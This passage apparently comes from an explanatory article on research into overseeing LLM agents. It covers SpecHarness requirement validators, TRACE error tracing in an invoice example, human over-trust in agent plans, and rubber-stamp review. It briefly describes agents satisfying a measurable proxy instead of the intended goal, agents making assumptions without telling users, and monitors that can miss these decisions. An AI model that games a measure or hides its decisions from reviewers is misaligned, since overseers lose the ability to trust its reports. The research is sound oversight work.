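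A stricter gate isn't always better. When validators could block completion before they had been shown to be reliable, the share of wrongly accepted runs fell slightly further, to 5.7 per cent. But the system then passed only 90.3 per cent of the tasks that the agent had solved without SpecHarness, compared with 96.8 per cent for the full version.

SpecHarness used 1.53 times as many tokens as the plain agent and took 1.24 times as long. These figures don't include the work of extracting obligations and testing validators. A company that matches thousands of invoices under the same rules can reuse that work, but for a single task the preparation might take more work than the task itself.

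### Requirements that stay advisory

SpecHarness doesn't enforce requirements that are subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify. The agent still sees them as advice, but they can't keep a task open. This is sensible because a validator for "the chart is easy to understand" would have to measure something else, such as the number of colours, and the agent would have a reason to satisfy that measure instead. Even experts often disagree when they grade professional work.

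The ledger therefore covers less of a goal when the goal is more open-ended. SpecHarness could turn "keep our supplier payments in order" into the obligations that every invoice reaches an end state and that no supplier receives the same payment twice. But "stay on good terms with suppliers" would remain advice, so an agent could meet every mandatory obligation and finish even if half the suppliers were looking for other customers.

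Across all seven models tested on SkillsBench, 164 runs with SpecHarness still failed, and 35 of those failures involved requirements outside mandatory enforcement. But every SkillsBench task has an automatic test, so its designers had chosen work that a program can judge. The share would probably be far higher for goals such as good research.

A requirement can also go unchecked because the language model overlooks it. On a separate set of development tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol found 77 of the 81 requirements that people had marked. The other four would have had no row in the ledger. A company using such a system should have the task's owner read the list of requirements before the agent starts. At the end, it should show the advisory requirements next to the mandatory ones and mark the advisory ones "for a person to judge", so that nobody thinks "complete" covers them.

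### An invoice approved under an old threshold

SpecHarness links each obligation to a passage of text but doesn't establish whether the text is still right. That question belongs to the part of a requirement's life that Gotel and Finkelstein found most neglected. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) illustrates a very ordinary mistake with an invented example involving an invoice.

A clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The company's written procedure, last updated in January 2024, calls for the standard checks on professional services under $50,000. The agent confirms that the supplier is approved, matches the invoice to a purchase order, finds a valid contract and checks the budget. Every tool works, and the agent advises the clerk to send the invoice for ordinary approval.

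But the company lowered the threshold in October 2024, and nobody updated the procedure. The new policy requires the procurement office to review professional services above $25,000 and normally requires three competing quotes. An internal audit flags the payment, and the clerk, who followed the agent's advice, complains to it.

TRACE, the system that Zhao and colleagues built at Amazon, starts from such complaints. One model detects that the user is dissatisfied. A second reads the record of the agent's work backwards from the final answer to find the earliest step that introduced the error, which in this case is when the agent read the procedure. A third model opens the procedure and the policy, finds that they conflict, and proposes a correction for the finance controller and the procurement manager to review.

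The agent had also seen two warnings. The supplier's database entry indicated that procurement should review its work, and the purchase order was still awaiting procurement's approval. The agent ignored both because the procedure didn't mention those fields. Someone who looked only at the agent's answer would blame its judgement, and might replace the model or tell it to be more careful. Someone who read the record could see that changing the number in the procedure would be easier and more effective.

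Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 60 synthetic records of failed conversations with known causes. It identified the exact faulty step in 72.7 per cent of cases and proposed the right kind of correction to the right file in 82 per cent. On ten complex records, it found the faulty step only 40 per cent of the time. For faults in the company's knowledge base, the system had to determine whether information was missing or wrong. It was correct 83 per cent of the time when it read the source documents, but only 33 per cent when it relied on the earlier analysis.

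This kind of record can show that an agent kept to its stated goal, but not that the goal was right. If SpecHarness had checked the invoice task against the old procedure, every obligation could have passed. Only an outside audit revealed the problem, and without it the clerk would have had no reason to complain.

Companies could catch some of these errors earlier by applying SpecHarness's rule on stale evidence to the sources themselves. If the procedure's entry named the procurement policy as its source, a new version of the policy would make the $50,000 threshold stale until the threshold's owner confirmed or changed it. That still wouldn't show whether $25,000 is a sensible threshold. Reviewing every consulting bill above that amount could cost more than it saves, and only someone who knows why the company chose the figure can say whether the reason still holds. The record should name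 the owner so that readers know whom to ask.

### Plans that people trusted too easily

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Better records may not help people judge agents better, even if the records are accurate.

Agents often present a plan before they act, so the user can compare it with the goal. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, and three of the six had faults.

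The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could change nothing.

| Task | Rating of the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

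Trust hardly varied, while the rate of correct outcomes ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. A participant who trusted all six plans would score 50 per cent on this measure, and the group scored 51 per cent.

A weakness of the measure is that a plan's rating doesn't always predict the outcome. Participants who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the result, but the measure counts their trust as a mistake. It counts trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the agent nearly always went on to choose an unsuitable itinerary. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. Nearly nine in ten participants trusted its plan, which put both exchanges into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of the exchanges.

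Letting people edit the plan didn't help much. In the two groups that could, 10 and 13 per cent of the currency tasks ended correctly. Editing also damaged good plans on the alarm task, where correct outcomes fell from 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that couldn't edit to 75 and 82 per cent in the groups that could. Approving each action helped more with the trip to Japan, raising correct outcomes from 6 to 23 per cent, probably because participants could see the unsuitable itinerary before accepting it. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate overall, and both increased their mental workload.

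He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group saw the same faults in a less convincing plan. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The participants were online workers with no stake in the trips or payments beyond a small bonus, so they may have been less suspicious than an accountant reviewing real invoices.

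### Checks that can't reveal the fault

Newer research on coding agents suggests that people can check an agent's work and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible error. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied substantially.

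A check can pass because it isn't able to reveal the fault. For example, the test that used 2 and 2 passed on a function that added instead of multiplying, since both give 4. So the record should show which faults each check could have detected, as well as whether it passed.

A detailed record of an agent's actions isn't enough for people to judge its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of actions. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. The researchers therefore tried an interface that lets people start from a higher-level specification and navigate to the detailed actions, which is similar to arranging the record by requirement.

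*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), describing what appears to be the same research, reports that the new interface raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing traceable goals, and its result gives reason to doubt that a well-organised record produces good judgement. Li and colleagues found that SpecHarness produced reports naming the requirement, the failed condition and the needed repair in 96.2 per cent of cases, compared with 42.5 per cent without it, but they didn't test whether people made better decisions with those reports.

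Links to sources may lead people to trust a result more than they should. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also describes experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer could similarly trust a record because it is full of links, without ever opening them. In FinBalance, the accounting benchmark, Gemini often cited the wrong documents for entries that were otherwise right.

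Reviewers still need access to the details of an agent's work, along with help finding the few that matter. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study of a coding agent that received human feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many internal faults can produce the same visible symptom.

One approach is to direct reviewers' attention to decisions the agent made without telling them. Such decisions include assumptions that filled a gap in the instructions and departures from what the user asked for. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring models can find these decisions and point to the evidence. If an invoice agent assumes that a missing currency means US dollars, the reviewer should see that assumption before a list of forty passed checks. Monitors can miss such decisions,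 so the full record of the agent's work still has to be available.

### When approval becomes a habit

People may review carefully at first and then stop. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on, and interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking instead of full review. GitLab, which sells software development tools, warns companies that habit and volume turn review into rubber-stamping. It considers a checkpoint where nobody really reviews the work worse than none, because it creates false confidence. This is a vendor's advice, not a controlled result, but it fits the interviews.

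The usual record of a review is only "accepted" or "rejected". As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, this makes an approval after careful review look the same as an automatic one. GitLab advises companies to reduce an agent's supervision only after it reaches a stated threshold, and suggests tracking how often people accept its output. If reviewers accept everything without checking it, the agent will reach any threshold based on that rate, and the company will reduce supervision even though nobody has reviewed the work.

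A company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting records with known faults, and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. A reviewer who approves 98 per cent of invoices could be doing excellent work if nearly all of the invoices are correct. But if the reviewer catches three of 20 inserted faulty invoices, the reviewer's detection rate is about 15 per cent.

That number changes which invoices are worth escalating. At the earlier costs of $400 for a wrong match and $8 for a review, the threshold falls from 98 per cent for a perfect reviewer to 1 − 8/(0.15 × 400), or about 87 per cent, for this one. Sending this person an invoice that is 90 per cent likely to be right therefore costs more than it saves. Twenty inserted records give only a rough estimate, so the company should repeat the test before relying on the figure.

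The amount of review an agent needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 96 more reviews, which leaves people less attention for the difficult cases.
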